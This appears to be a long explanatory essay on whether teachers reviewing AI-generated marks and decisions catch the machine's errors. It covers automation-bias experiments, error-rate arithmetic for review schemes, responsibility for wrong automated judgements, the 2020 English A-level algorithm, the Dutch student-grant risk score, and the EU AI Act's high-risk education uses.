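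Better models would also strengthen the case for delegation, because leaving decisions to a tutor would expose students to more mistakes that a machine would avoid. Tasioulas accepts that gains in accuracy might outweigh the value of answerability, but doesn't say how large those gains would have to be.

In Hannah's case, the university can largely avoid the choice. It could let the system grant extensions on its own but pass every request it would refuse to a tutor, who decides afresh. Most bereaved students would get a quick answer, and a person would consider every request before it was refused. In the earlier example, the system alone would wrongly refuse 4 students and tutors alone would wrongly refuse 12. Together they would wrongly refuse at most 4, because both the system and the tutor would have to get a case wrong.

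The arrangement would probably grant some extensions that students don't deserve. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Here the extra mistakes would all favour students, and an undeserved ten-day extension does little harm.

When a school suspects abuse, it can't simply adopt a rule of always reporting or never reporting, because a wrong report can harm a family and a missed one can leave a child in danger. If a machine were clearly more accurate at these decisions, insisting that a person decide would mean accepting serious harm to some children for the sake of answerability and care.

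## Does a teacher who reviews the machine's output catch its mistakes?

Hannah's university could safely pass refused requests to a tutor because the tutor would decide them from scratch. Many schools instead ask a teacher to review and approve the machine's output. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, a professor at the university's business school, describes this check as the standard reassurance whenever AI is used for a new kind of decision. The check makes marks more accurate only if the teacher notices the wrong ones and leaves the right ones alone.

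A teacher reviewing a machine's output can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept the output without checking it properly. For example, a tired teacher might approve a mark of 52 for an essay that deserves 65. The opposite mistake is under-reliance, or rejecting good advice. A teacher who distrusts the software might cut a correct 65 to 58.

Researchers have to measure both the wrong marks a reviewer corrects and the right marks the reviewer spoils, because a useless reviewer can score perfectly on one of them by changing every mark or by changing none. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests of how well people work with AI. They count the share of errors a person corrects and the share of correct statements the person wrongly changes. They point out that a test that counted only corrected errors would reward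 people for being suspicious of the AI.

It also matters what the reviewer would have done alone, since a teacher who approves a wrong mark might have given the same mark herself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, deals with this by having people judge each case without the AI and then with it. A case counts as automation bias only if the person was right at first and switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. The study also measures anchoring, the pull of a suggested number:

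pull = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI's|)

If a teacher would have given an essay 70 but settles on 64 after seeing the machine's 60, the teacher has moved 6 of the 10 points towards the machine's mark, which is a pull of 0.6. The pull would be 0 if the teacher ignored the machine and 1 if the teacher adopted its mark.

### The same wrong mark from a machine or a colleague

The largest experiment with teachers comes from Greece. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a piece of work with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and others saw work with only one, for which it was 2. The researchers told half the teachers that the 5 came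 from a colleague and half that it came from an AI system, and asked them all for their own mark.

Teachers were somewhat more willing to let an unfairly low mark stand when they thought an AI had suggested it. When the suggestion was too harsh, their final marks averaged about 1.6 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from an AI, and 1.4 if they thought it came from a colleague. The simple difference between these averages is about 14%, but after adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%.

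When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Teachers also ended up further from the fair mark in this case, by 1.8 to 1.9 points. They may have been reluctant to give anyone 2 out of 10.

The amount of error that survived under either label matters more than the label itself. The suggested mark was 3 points out, and because the answers had already been checked, teachers only had to count the correct ones. Even so, when the suggestion was too harsh, about half of the error remained on average. Errors should be harder to spot in real scripts, where the answers haven't already been checked. But the survey took about seven minutes and no real pupil's mark depended on it, so some teachers may have taken less care than usual.

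The experiment can't show how much the suggestion itself influenced teachers, because no group marked the work without one. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it competent, but that explanation fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's.

Two trials in the AEA RCT Registry could help answer this question, though neither seems to have published results yet. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* describes a survey in which teachers mark several pieces of work after seeing no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with a reason for it. *Teacher Biases and AI* describes a trial of whether access to a chatbot changes teachers' marks and biases.

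### Tutors who overruled good advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They counted praise as effective if it named something specific the student did and credited effort over talent. Participants judged 20 replies without AI help and 20 in each of several conditions with an AI verdict. The researchers chose the replies so that the AI was right about exactly 16 of every 20.

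The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer.

| | No AI | AI's verdict | Verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, on replies the AI got wrong | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| Tutors, on replies the AI got right | 25% | 21% | 16% |
| Others, on replies the AI got wrong | 54% | 76% | 80% |
| Others, on replies the AI got right | 22% | 13% | 12% |

The first column shows why a comparison without AI is necessary. For the replies that the AI misjudged, seeing its verdict raised the tutors' error rate by 14 percentage points, from about half without any advice to about two-thirds. The two-thirds figure alone would suggest severe automation bias.

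The tutors made more errors by overruling the AI when it was right than by accepting its verdict when it was wrong. Out of 100 replies, the AI would misjudge 20. Tutors who saw its verdicts would correct about 7 of those errors but overturn about 16 of its 80 correct answers. Their accuracy was 70%, almost the same as without the verdicts, while the AI alone scored 80%. The other participants followed its advice more often and did slightly better, at 74%.

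Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also raised the tutors' average time per reply from about 6 seconds to 10 without significantly improving accuracy. A school that hopes explanations will make its teachers better reviewers should therefore check whether they do.

These tutors' results may not apply to experienced teachers. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and without AI they did no better than people with no tutoring background. The AI was better at the task than they were, so they had little to add.

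Reviewers can add more when they mark about as well as the machine. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), expert markers' agreement with the reference marks (kappa) rose from 0.71 to 0.77 when they saw a language model's marks and explanations. The model alone scored 0.73. Novices with the same help reached about the experts' level.

Professional expertise doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own observations, although both came partly from the same evidence. Contextual information that the AI lacked did help. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can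 learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person with AI help.

### Asked to oversee, they marked

Unlike these experiments, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes how people behave when given a stack of machine-marked scripts. It reports on four workshops with 12 people who had marked psychology or programming tests before. Each group received a model answer and had 20 minutes to check whether an AI system had marked 82 answers correctly, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

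Most of the reviewers tried to mark every answer again and compare their mark with the machine's, but they soon found that they couldn't finish. Many felt frustrated, bored or useless. One said that the layout had made them slip back into "old habits of grading exams". If every reviewer works like this, the machine saves no time, and if the deadline comes before they finish, the last scripts in the pile get no review.

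On reflection, the participants preferred to check only some of the answers, but they disagreed about which. Some would look at zeros, full marks and unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worst. Others would look at students who had narrowly failed, or at whatever was quickest to check. One person who focused on full marks felt bad about taking points away. Another looked only for students who might have failed because of harsh marking, and reasoned that extra points hurt nobody.

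Choosing which scripts to review is therefore also an ethical decision. Checking only narrow fails protects students from failing because of a harsh mark, but it leaves overly generous marks in place, and those can hurt other students competing for the same university places. The school should make this choice for all its reviewers, so that a student's chance of a correction doesn't depend on which teacher reviews the scripts.

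The groups also designed screens for reviewing the AI's marks. Two of them left out any button for accepting an individual mark, so that reviewers would not feel they had to decide on every script. Other ideas were to sort answers by the AI's confidence and to display borderline cases separately. Nobody has tested these designs, and the workshops did not measure how many errors people caught.

### When students do the checking

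Students also notice errors. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot in Washington State in which 19 teachers used an AI marking platform for 936 pieces of work. In over three-quarters of the classrooms, the AI marked more than 80% of the submitted work. Teachers saw the AI's feedback before returning their own marks, though they could let students see it straight away.

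Some of the AI's errors were obvious. One teacher had set an assessment out of 10 and found that the AI had marked some students out of 20. Other teachers said that it deducted points for things outside the rubric. Low scores with glowing comments confused an English teacher's students, who asked her whether the grade was accurate. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the pilot, says that teachers often stepped in to explain the feedback and often adjusted or ignored the AI's scores, but found its written comments more useful.

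A science teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than her own, but when she asked her students whether it could mark all their work, they all said no. They wanted her to see their "jokes and emotions".

We can't tell from the pilot how many errors the teachers caught, because nobody re-marked the work independently. The teachers were volunteers, they reported the students' views on the students' behalf, and some of the researchers work for the platform's developer. But the pilot does suggest an easy safeguard, which is to show students the reasons for a mark while the teacher can still change it. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) recommends this because about 5–10% of marks may be wrong even after people have reviewed the best model's work.

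As with appeals, students will mostly report marks that are too low. The Greek teachers were more inclined to leave these errors uncorrected when an AI had made them, so student reports and teacher review could complement each other.

### Can a rule requiring review make things worse?

Green (2021) thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on oversight of government algorithms and argues, roughly:

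1. The policies expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this.
3. The promise of oversight still reassures the public and makes it easier to adopt flawed systems.
4. So the policies legitimise these systems without making them safe.

Suppose a marking program gets one in ten grades wrong, so a school would never let it decide grades alone. The supplier points out that a teacher will approve every grade, and the school buys the program. If the teachers then catch few of the errors, their review has made the program acceptable to the school without making the grades much more accurate. The teacher who approved a wrong grade may also get the blame for it.

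Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case through a democratic process.

One reply is that poor results from badly designed review are a reason to design it better. Nobody should expect a teacher to check an answer in 15 seconds, and if she fails, we learn little about how well she would do with more time and fewer scripts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly holds that oversight can be effective if organisations structure it carefully, although it calls many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems overly optimistic.

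The improved essay marking supports this reply, and Green's second step is too sweeping if he means that review never helps. But the tutoring experiment shows that a change that seems sensible, such as adding reasons, can make people more likely to accept errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of some systems, should also require tests of whether that oversight works.

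Even if the two sides agreed on such tests, they would still disagree about a school that wants to start using a system now and improve the review later. Green would make the school wait for the evidence. His opponents could answer that the school's current markers also make mistakes, which would continue while it waits. That answer is persuasive only if the school knows roughly how often its own markers are wrong.

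### When the teacher should see the machine's mark

The simplest way to stop a machine's mark from influencing a teacher is to hide it until she has given her own. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) reports a university experiment in which teaching assistants saw the AI's draft feedback only after they had finished marking, so the draft could save them writing time without affecting the mark.

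Marking work before seeing the machine's mark takes as long as marking without a machine, so this method suits decisions that are rare and serious. A head choosing between detention and suspension for Leo can write down her choice and reasons before she reads the software's recommendation. If the two differ, she has a reason to look again, and a colleague can see whether she changed her mind because of a new argument or only because the software's recommendation was different.

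Double marking, as in the design Williamson describes, also keeps the teacher's mark separate from the machine's. The school has to decide how far apart the two marks must be before a second person looks at the work. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), two people who marked the same 570 computer vision exams differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. A university that investigated every two-mark gap would spend much of that effort on ordinary human disagreement.

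### Which scripts to check

Most schools can't afford to have a teacher mark everything twice, so they must choose between reviewing every script quickly and reviewing only some. In an invented example, a machine marks 1,000 scripts and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the wrong marks they see but also wrongly change 2% of the right ones.

- **Review all 1,000.** Reviewers correct 60 of the 100 errors and spoil 18 of the 900 correct marks. That leaves 40 + 18 = 58 wrong.
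- **Review 200 scripts that the system flags as uncertain.** Suppose these contain half of the errors. Reviewers correct 30 of the 50 and spoil 3 of the 150 correct marks. With the 50 errors nobody looked at, 50 + 20 + 3 = 73 marks are wrong.
- **Review 100 scripts at random.** These contain about 10 errors. Reviewers correct 6 and spoil about 2, which leaves about 96 wrong.

For comparison, suppose a teacher marks all 1,000 scripts without seeing the machine's marks, and also gets 100 wrong. If the teacher's errors are independent of the machine's, both will be wrong about 10 scripts. In the worst case, they give the same wrong mark on all 10 and nobody notices. They will disagree about another 180, and if a second teacher settles 90% of these correctly, 18 will stay wrong, for a total of 28.

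The table assumes that a review takes 3 minutes and that marking a script from scratch takes 6.

| Arrangement | Wrong marks left | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | None |
| Random 100 | About 96 | 5 hours |
| Flagged 200 | 73 | 10 hours |
| All 1,000 | 58 | 50 hours |
| Double marking | 28 | 118 hours |

Reviewing the flagged scripts removes 2.7 errors per hour. Reviewing the other 800 scripts takes another 40 hours and removes only 15 more errors, or about one every 2 hours 40 minutes. That extra time probably isn't worthwhile for a weekly quiz, but it is if each error could lose someone a university place.

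The advantage of double marking depends on the teacher and the machine making independent errors. If some scripts are hard for everyone, and the teacher and the machine give the same wrong mark to 40 of them, 52 wrong marks will remain. That is hardly better than reviewing every script, and it costs more than twice as much.

Reviewing flagged scripts works only if those scripts are more likely to be wrongly marked. If the 200 flagged scripts contained no more errors than any other 200, about 92 wrong marks would remain. This is a real risk, since Corsi and colleagues found that their models' stated confidence did not predict accuracy. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends flagging inconsistent and incomplete marking as well as uncertain cases. A school could have the machine mark each script several times and flag those whose marks vary, though this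 would miss mistakes the machine makes every time. Flagged scripts may also be harder for people to mark. In the essay-scoring study, human markers did worse than usual on the essays with low confidence scores, though still better than the model.

A random sample corrects few errors, but it can show that something has gone badly wrong. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, a short instruction to mark strictly raised the average error of 14 of 17 freely downloadable models to at least 8 marks out of 35. If a similar change made half the marks in the example wrong, reviewers of a random 100 would change about 31 of them, up from the usual 8. The school could then withhold all the results. Flags might not reveal the problem, because the machine could be confident in its wrong marks.

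The sample would understate the error rate, though. Reviewers who change 8 marks out of 100 might report that 8% are wrong when the true figure is 10%. For an accurate estimate, the school would need to have teachers mark the sample without seeing the machine's marks. It would also need to include some unflagged scripts to find errors that the flags miss.

### When review does more harm than good

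Review can also add errors. If a share e of the marks is wrong, and reviewers correct a share h of the wrong marks and spoil a share f of the right ones, review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × h > (1 − e) × f, which is the same as e > f / (f + h)

If reviewers correct 60% of the machine's errors (h) and spoil 2% of its correct marks (f), review reduces the total number of errors only when the machine gets more than 3.2% of scripts wrong. If a better machine got only 20 of the 1,000 scripts wrong, the same reviewers would correct 12 of them but spoil about 20 correct marks, leaving 28 errors. As machines improve, a school therefore needs more careful reviewers, or should have them check only the kinds of scripts where errors are common.

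The reviewers in the example are also much better than the tutors who judged praise. Those tutors corrected 34% of the AI's errors and overturned 21% of its correct answers, so their review would have helped only if the AI had been wrong more than about 38% of the time. School reviewers with the same rates would turn the machine's 100 wrong marks into about 250. Marking a script is a different task from giving a yes-or-no verdict on a sentence of praise, and teachers may do far better at it, but a school shouldn't assume they will.

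The formula counts every error equally, but correcting one mark that is 30 points too low may be worth making several others wrong by a single point. A school could ask its reviewers to look only for large errors. The formula also works only if someone can say which marks are wrong. There is no answer key for Leo's punishment, and a head who overrules the software may be using facts it didn't have.

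The time staff spend correcting output may not fall with practice either. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* describes seven maths teachers who used ChatGPT to write word problems about their pupils' interests and kept having to fix the results. Candace Walkington, who led the study, said the effort hadn't shrunk over three years, even with training.

A school can test its own reviewers with little effort. It could take 100 old scripts with well-established marks, change 20 of the marks, and mix the scripts into the reviewers' pile, then remove them before releasing any results. Some of the 80 unchanged marks should look surprising, such as a high mark for an untidy script, to show whether reviewers leave correct marks alone. At 3 minutes a script, the test would take five hours.

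## Who is responsible when an automated judgement about a student is wrong?

Priya's essay deserves 65, but a marking program gives it 52, and her teacher, Mrs Hall, approves the mark along with 299 others. Priya misses the grade she needed for university. If she asks who is responsible for this invented mistake, she could mean any of four things:

- **Causal responsibility:** whose actions led to the mark. The supplier built the program, the head bought it and Mrs Hall approved its output.
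- **Moral responsibility:** who deserves blame.
- **Legal responsibility:** who has to pay or put things right under the law. This can be someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness.
- **Accountability:** who owes Priya an explanation and a correction.

Mrs Hall helped cause the mistake, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew and how much time she had. The school may owe Priya a new mark even if nobody there was careless.

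### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that some machines make mistakes for which nobody deserves blame. He holds that we can fairly blame people only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual determines who meets these conditions. It tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for how she uses it, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else.

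Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and he misses an expensive meeting. The people in the building did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer can say that the lift changed its own settings in ways nobody could predict. Matthias thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

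Mrs Hall might fail both of his conditions. She may not have known that the program undervalues short, plain sentences, and she had little choice if the head told her to release the marks by five o'clock. The supplier's engineers may not have known either, because the model learned to do this from its training data.

In a footnote, Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check the machine's output, because people build such machines for places that have no expert. If every machine could have one, he says, nobody would need the machine. His argument doesn't fully apply to marking, since checking a mark can take less time than giving one. But a school that buys a marking program because its teachers are overworked has a similar problem, because those teachers may have little time to check the marks.

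The argument has two weaknesses when applied to schools. First, many marking programs don't learn while in use. They change when the supplier updates them, so someone decides when that happens and can test the new version first. Second, people can be at fault for not knowing something they could have found out. The head couldn't have predicted Priya's 52, but she could have tested the program on old scripts to see how often it was badly wrong.

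Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that responsibility gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations have long had a "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to a harm and each has a reasonable excuse. The supplier can say that the school should have tested the program, the head can say that a teacher approved the mark, and Mrs Hall can say that she had only seconds to look at it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues by contrast that AI brings an abundance of responsibility. Priya's case could fit either description, because many people contributed to it but each can point to someone else.

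### Can a school close the gap in advance?

A school can prevent some of these excuses by assigning duties before it uses the program. If the head has a duty to test it and doesn't, she is to blame for skipping the test, even though she couldn't foresee what would happen to Priya. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this forward-looking responsibility "active", and warn that people who build or use AI may not realise they have it.

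Two other philosophers, Simpson and Müller, think that some gaps in blame are acceptable. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe their view, a bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. The same could apply to AI if its makers reduced failures as far as technically feasible and kept the risk low both for each person and overall. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this view takes for granted what counts as reasonable precautions for AI. Engineers know this for bridges, but people still disagree about it for AI.

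The objection is weaker for marking than for most uses of AI. Exam boards already know how to compare markers, plant test scripts and investigate large differences, so they could set a reasonable standard for a marking program. It would be much harder to set one for a chatbot that advises a head on whether to suspend a pupil.

Even if everyone does their duty, some students will get the wrong mark. In that case nobody is to blame, but the school still owes those students an explanation and a correction.

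### What would give a school real control?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for keeping people in control of a machine. They wrote mainly about weapons, but wanted their account to apply more widely. Like Baum and Laux, they argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough, and they quote the example of an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on.

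The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. A school could test this by editing pupils' essays and checking that the mark rises when the argument improves, but not when the sentences merely get longer. Corsi and colleagues found that models' marks rose with sentence complexity, which suggests that some programs might fail this test.

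The school also has to decide whose reasons the system should follow before it configures the software. The teacher of the pupil with 48 marks might want effort to count, while a college that relies on the result might not, and no program can satisfy both.

The tracing condition requires that people can always trace the outcome to at least one person involved in the system's design or use. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of doctors' attitudes to AI, quotes a fuller version, which requires that person to have a "proper moral understanding" of what the system does. Mrs Hall doesn't meet this condition just by clicking "approve". A deputy head who ran the trials, knows the program's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for its mistakes might meet it without seeing Priya's essay.

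By this account, a school can have control over marks without a teacher approving each one, and a teacher's approval doesn't guarantee that control. This is an advantage over rules that only require a person to be involved. However, the account covers the conditions for blame more fully than what Priya should get when those conditions aren't met.

### Blame falls on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can act like the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

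Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading operators relied on misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Headlines blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault and other people had designed the control room. Elish accepts that the operators contributed to the accident, but she objects that the blame concentrated on them when others had shaped what they could see and do.

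Suppose a teacher has three hours to check a program's marks on 300 scripts, or 36 seconds each, and 30 of the marks are wrong. If she corrects 60% of these errors, which would be impressive at that speed, she still approves 12 wrong marks. The school's records show her name beside each one, but probably not the workload the head gave her or the supplier's latest update to the program.

A teacher would deserve more blame for a wrong automated mark if she'd had plenty of time and training and had approved the marks without opening the scripts. To judge this, an investigator needs to know how much time and training the school gave her, as well as what she clicked.

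### England's A-level grades in 2020

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, faced these questions on a national scale in 2020. Because of COVID-19, the government had cancelled the summer exams, including A levels, which most applicants to English universities take at 18. Teachers instead sent in the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest.

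According to the regulator's *Executive summary* (2020), almost all the teachers it interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level results at B or above from 51% to 65% in one year. Some schools also graded more generously than others, so using the teachers' grades unchanged would have been unfair to students with stricter teachers.

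Ofqual therefore had exam boards adjust the grades with a statistical model. In simplified form, it worked like this:

1. Look up the school's recent results in the subject.
2. Adjust them if this year's students had better or worse earlier exam results than previous students.
3. Give out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teacher's ranking.

Suppose the first two steps predicted that a quarter of a class of 20 would get an A or better. The top five students would get those grades, and the sixth would get a B even if her teacher had given her an A. The model also ignored whether a school was improving. Ofqual (2020) explained that most schools' results varied too unpredictably to project a trend.

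#### Why small classes gained

Past results are a poor guide to a class of three, so Ofqual left small classes' grades to their teachers. Its full report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), gives the formula. It combines the number of students this year (n) with the number in the past data (m):

H = 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/m)

If H was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, the statistical prediction determined how many students got each grade. Between 5 and 15, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − H)/10. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past students has an H of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30% and the prediction for 70%.

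Students in small classes did well because those classes kept their teachers' grades, which were generous on average. In Latin, 72% of schools had classes small enough for this, and the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In psychology, where 8% of schools had such small classes, the share was only 0.5 points above the prediction.

In 2020, the share of results at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Smaller classes at private schools probably explain much of the difference. The regulator reported that changes vary by type of school in any year, but the changes at private schools and colleges differed by 4.4 points in 2020, compared with 0.8 the year before.

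#### How many grades fell

Of 718,276 A-level grades, the model lowered 39.1%, or about 281,000, below what the teachers had submitted.

| Change from the teacher's grade | Share of grades |
|---|---|
| Down by three or more | 0.2% |
| Down by two | 3.3% |
| Down by one | 35.6% |
| No change | 58.7% |
| Up by one | 2.2% |

Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a student can lose a university place over one grade. A lowered grade wasn't necessarily wrong, since many teachers had been too generous, and nobody can know what each student would have got in the exam.

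#### Appeals and the reversal

Students had almost no way to challenge a result. They couldn't appeal on the ground that their teacher had misjudged their grade or ranking. A school could appeal if an exam board had used the wrong data or processed it incorrectly, and Ofqual later allowed appeals from schools whose past results were clearly unrepresentative. Neither route helped an unusually strong student at an ordinary school if the exam board had applied the model correctly. She could sit an exam in the autumn, but her university course would already have started.

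There were warnings. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a set of disclosed official emails, includes a Labour Party statement claiming that a similar model, used in Scotland days earlier, had reduced disadvantaged pupils' results at more than twice the rate of their better-off peers'. Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence that its process had introduced bias, and it had told schools in a *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that its model gave the "fairest and most accurate results possible".

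On 11 August, two days before English students got their results, the government promised that they could use their mock exam results in appeals. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students got either the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. At least 37.7% of A-level grades were therefore A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. This helped many students but disadvantaged those with strict teachers.

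#### Who answered for it

Ofqual's chair and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, both apologised. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned, and the government removed the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education. Williamson stayed in his job for another year. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

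The model didn't learn or change by itself, although the phrase suggests a machine that had escaped control. In April, the education secretary directed Ofqual to keep overall results similar to previous years' as far as possible. Ofqual then compared several models, simulated how much small classes would gain and chose the thresholds of 5 and 15. It considered lowering larger classes' grades to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to those students. The people in charge had the knowledge and control that Matthias requires, so there was no responsibility gap.

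It is harder to say how much blame they deserve, because they had a few months to replace a whole exam season and every option would have been unfair to someone. The lack of a proper appeal is less excusable. Ofqual knew that a model that predicts a school's results fairly well will still be wrong about some students, and those students needed a way to show that their grades were wrong.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

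In the Netherlands, officials reviewed the students flagged by a risk score, but this didn't make the process fair. Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and some claim it while living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk score to help choose whose address to check. Students scored higher if they were younger, were on a vocational course or lived close to their parents. Staff chose cases from the resulting list, and inspectors visited the addresses.

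The score didn't use ethnicity, but students from migrant families more often had the characteristics it counted, so DUO checked them more often. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That November, it said it would repay about €61 million to more than 10,000 students, because the evidence against them came from an unlawful selection.

An inspector could have judged every case correctly without noticing that one group was checked more often than another. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 students, of whom 50 break the rules. If the agency checks a random 40% of one group and a random 10% of the other, inspectors will catch about 20 students in the first and 5 in the second. It will look as if students in the first group break the rules four times as often. Only someone who compares the selection rates, or checks a random sample of all students, can see that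 the groups are alike.

The repayments also show that a state can correct a wrong without first finding an individual to blame. Some of the students who got money back had probably broken the rules. The government repaid them anyway, because the fault lay in how it had chosen whom to investigate. A university that finds its cheating detector was unfair to one group could likewise reopen every case the detector started, instead of waiting for each student to appeal.

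### Dividing up the duties

Kieser and colleagues divide responsibility between a system's developers and the teachers and students who use it. Developers should collect only the data they need, keep it representative and up to date, and choose a measure of success that fits the system's purpose. Overall accuracy doesn't fit the purpose of an early-warning system. Teachers should use a system only for the tasks and kinds of students it was built for. Students should question its output and tell teachers about problems. People should keep the final say in high-stakes decisions.

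*Using AI with confidence*, by NCFE, an English awarding body for vocational qualifications, lists the duties of schools and colleges that mark coursework themselves. They must train their assessors, monitor the AI's output for errors and bias, and tell staff what to do when they disagree with it. They also need an agreement with any outside supplier and a way for students to complain.

The table combines the two sets of duties and adds a few that the cases above suggest, such as announcing updates and looking for other affected students.

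| | Before the system is used | When a result may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Test it on similar students, explain its limits and announce updates | Find the cause and warn other schools |
| School or university | Test it locally, train staff and give them enough time | Explain and correct the result, and look for other affected students |
| Teacher | Use it only for its intended purpose and report problems | Look at the work again and change the mark if necessary |
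| Student | Learn how the school uses it | Say what seems wrong, if able to |

The last duty is deliberately light. A 13-year-old may not recognise an unfair mark, so the school can't take a student's silence to mean the mark is fair.

### Is this fair to the teacher?

NCFE says that assessors "remain fully accountable" for their marks and feedback, even when they use AI. They must review every piece of work in full, which NCFE admits may reduce the time saved. The rule makes sense because it gives Priya a particular person to ask and Mrs Hall a reason to read the essay. Mrs Hall is also better placed than the supplier to see that 52 is too low.

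The rule is fair if the school gives teachers enough time to follow it. If a full review takes 10 minutes, 300 essays will take 50 hours. A head who allows three hours makes it impossible for Mrs Hall to follow the rule, so the head should take most of the blame for the resulting errors. Mrs Hall could refuse to approve the marks, but a new teacher on a temporary contract may not dare to.

In Ash and Senseman's survey, most US teachers had no guidance on using AI for grading. NCFE requires training, but it lists documented testing of the system before use only as good practice. This leaves the assessor fully accountable for marks from a program that the school may never have tested. Schools should have to show how accurate a program is before they expect any assessor to rely on it.

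Mrs Hall needs to know how often the program is wrong, on which kinds of work, and whether it has changed since the last test, but she doesn't need to understand its inner workings. If the supplier won't tell her these things and the school hasn't found out, she can still reread Priya's essay and correct the mark, but she can't take responsibility for the program.

A school could show this division by giving teachers two buttons. "Reviewed" would mean the teacher had read the work and stood by the mark. "Released without full review" would mean the school had chosen to rely on the program, and the record would include the name of the senior member of staff who made that choice. Priya could then ask Mrs Hall to review her essay, and ask the head why nobody had read it the first time.

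## Where does the law require a person to decide?

A school that releases marks without a full review may be breaking the law, depending on where it is. Few laws require a person to make each decision about a student. More often, the law requires that someone can overrule the machine, or that the student can ask a person to review the decision.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their intended use. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, quotes the four uses in education that the Act lists as high-risk:

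- deciding who gets into a school, university or training course, or assigning students to one
- evaluating what students have learned, including to steer their learning
- assessing what level of education a student should receive or can access
- watching for prohibited behaviour during tests

The Act's preamble gives the reason in Recital 56, which is that these systems can shape the course of a person's education and career.

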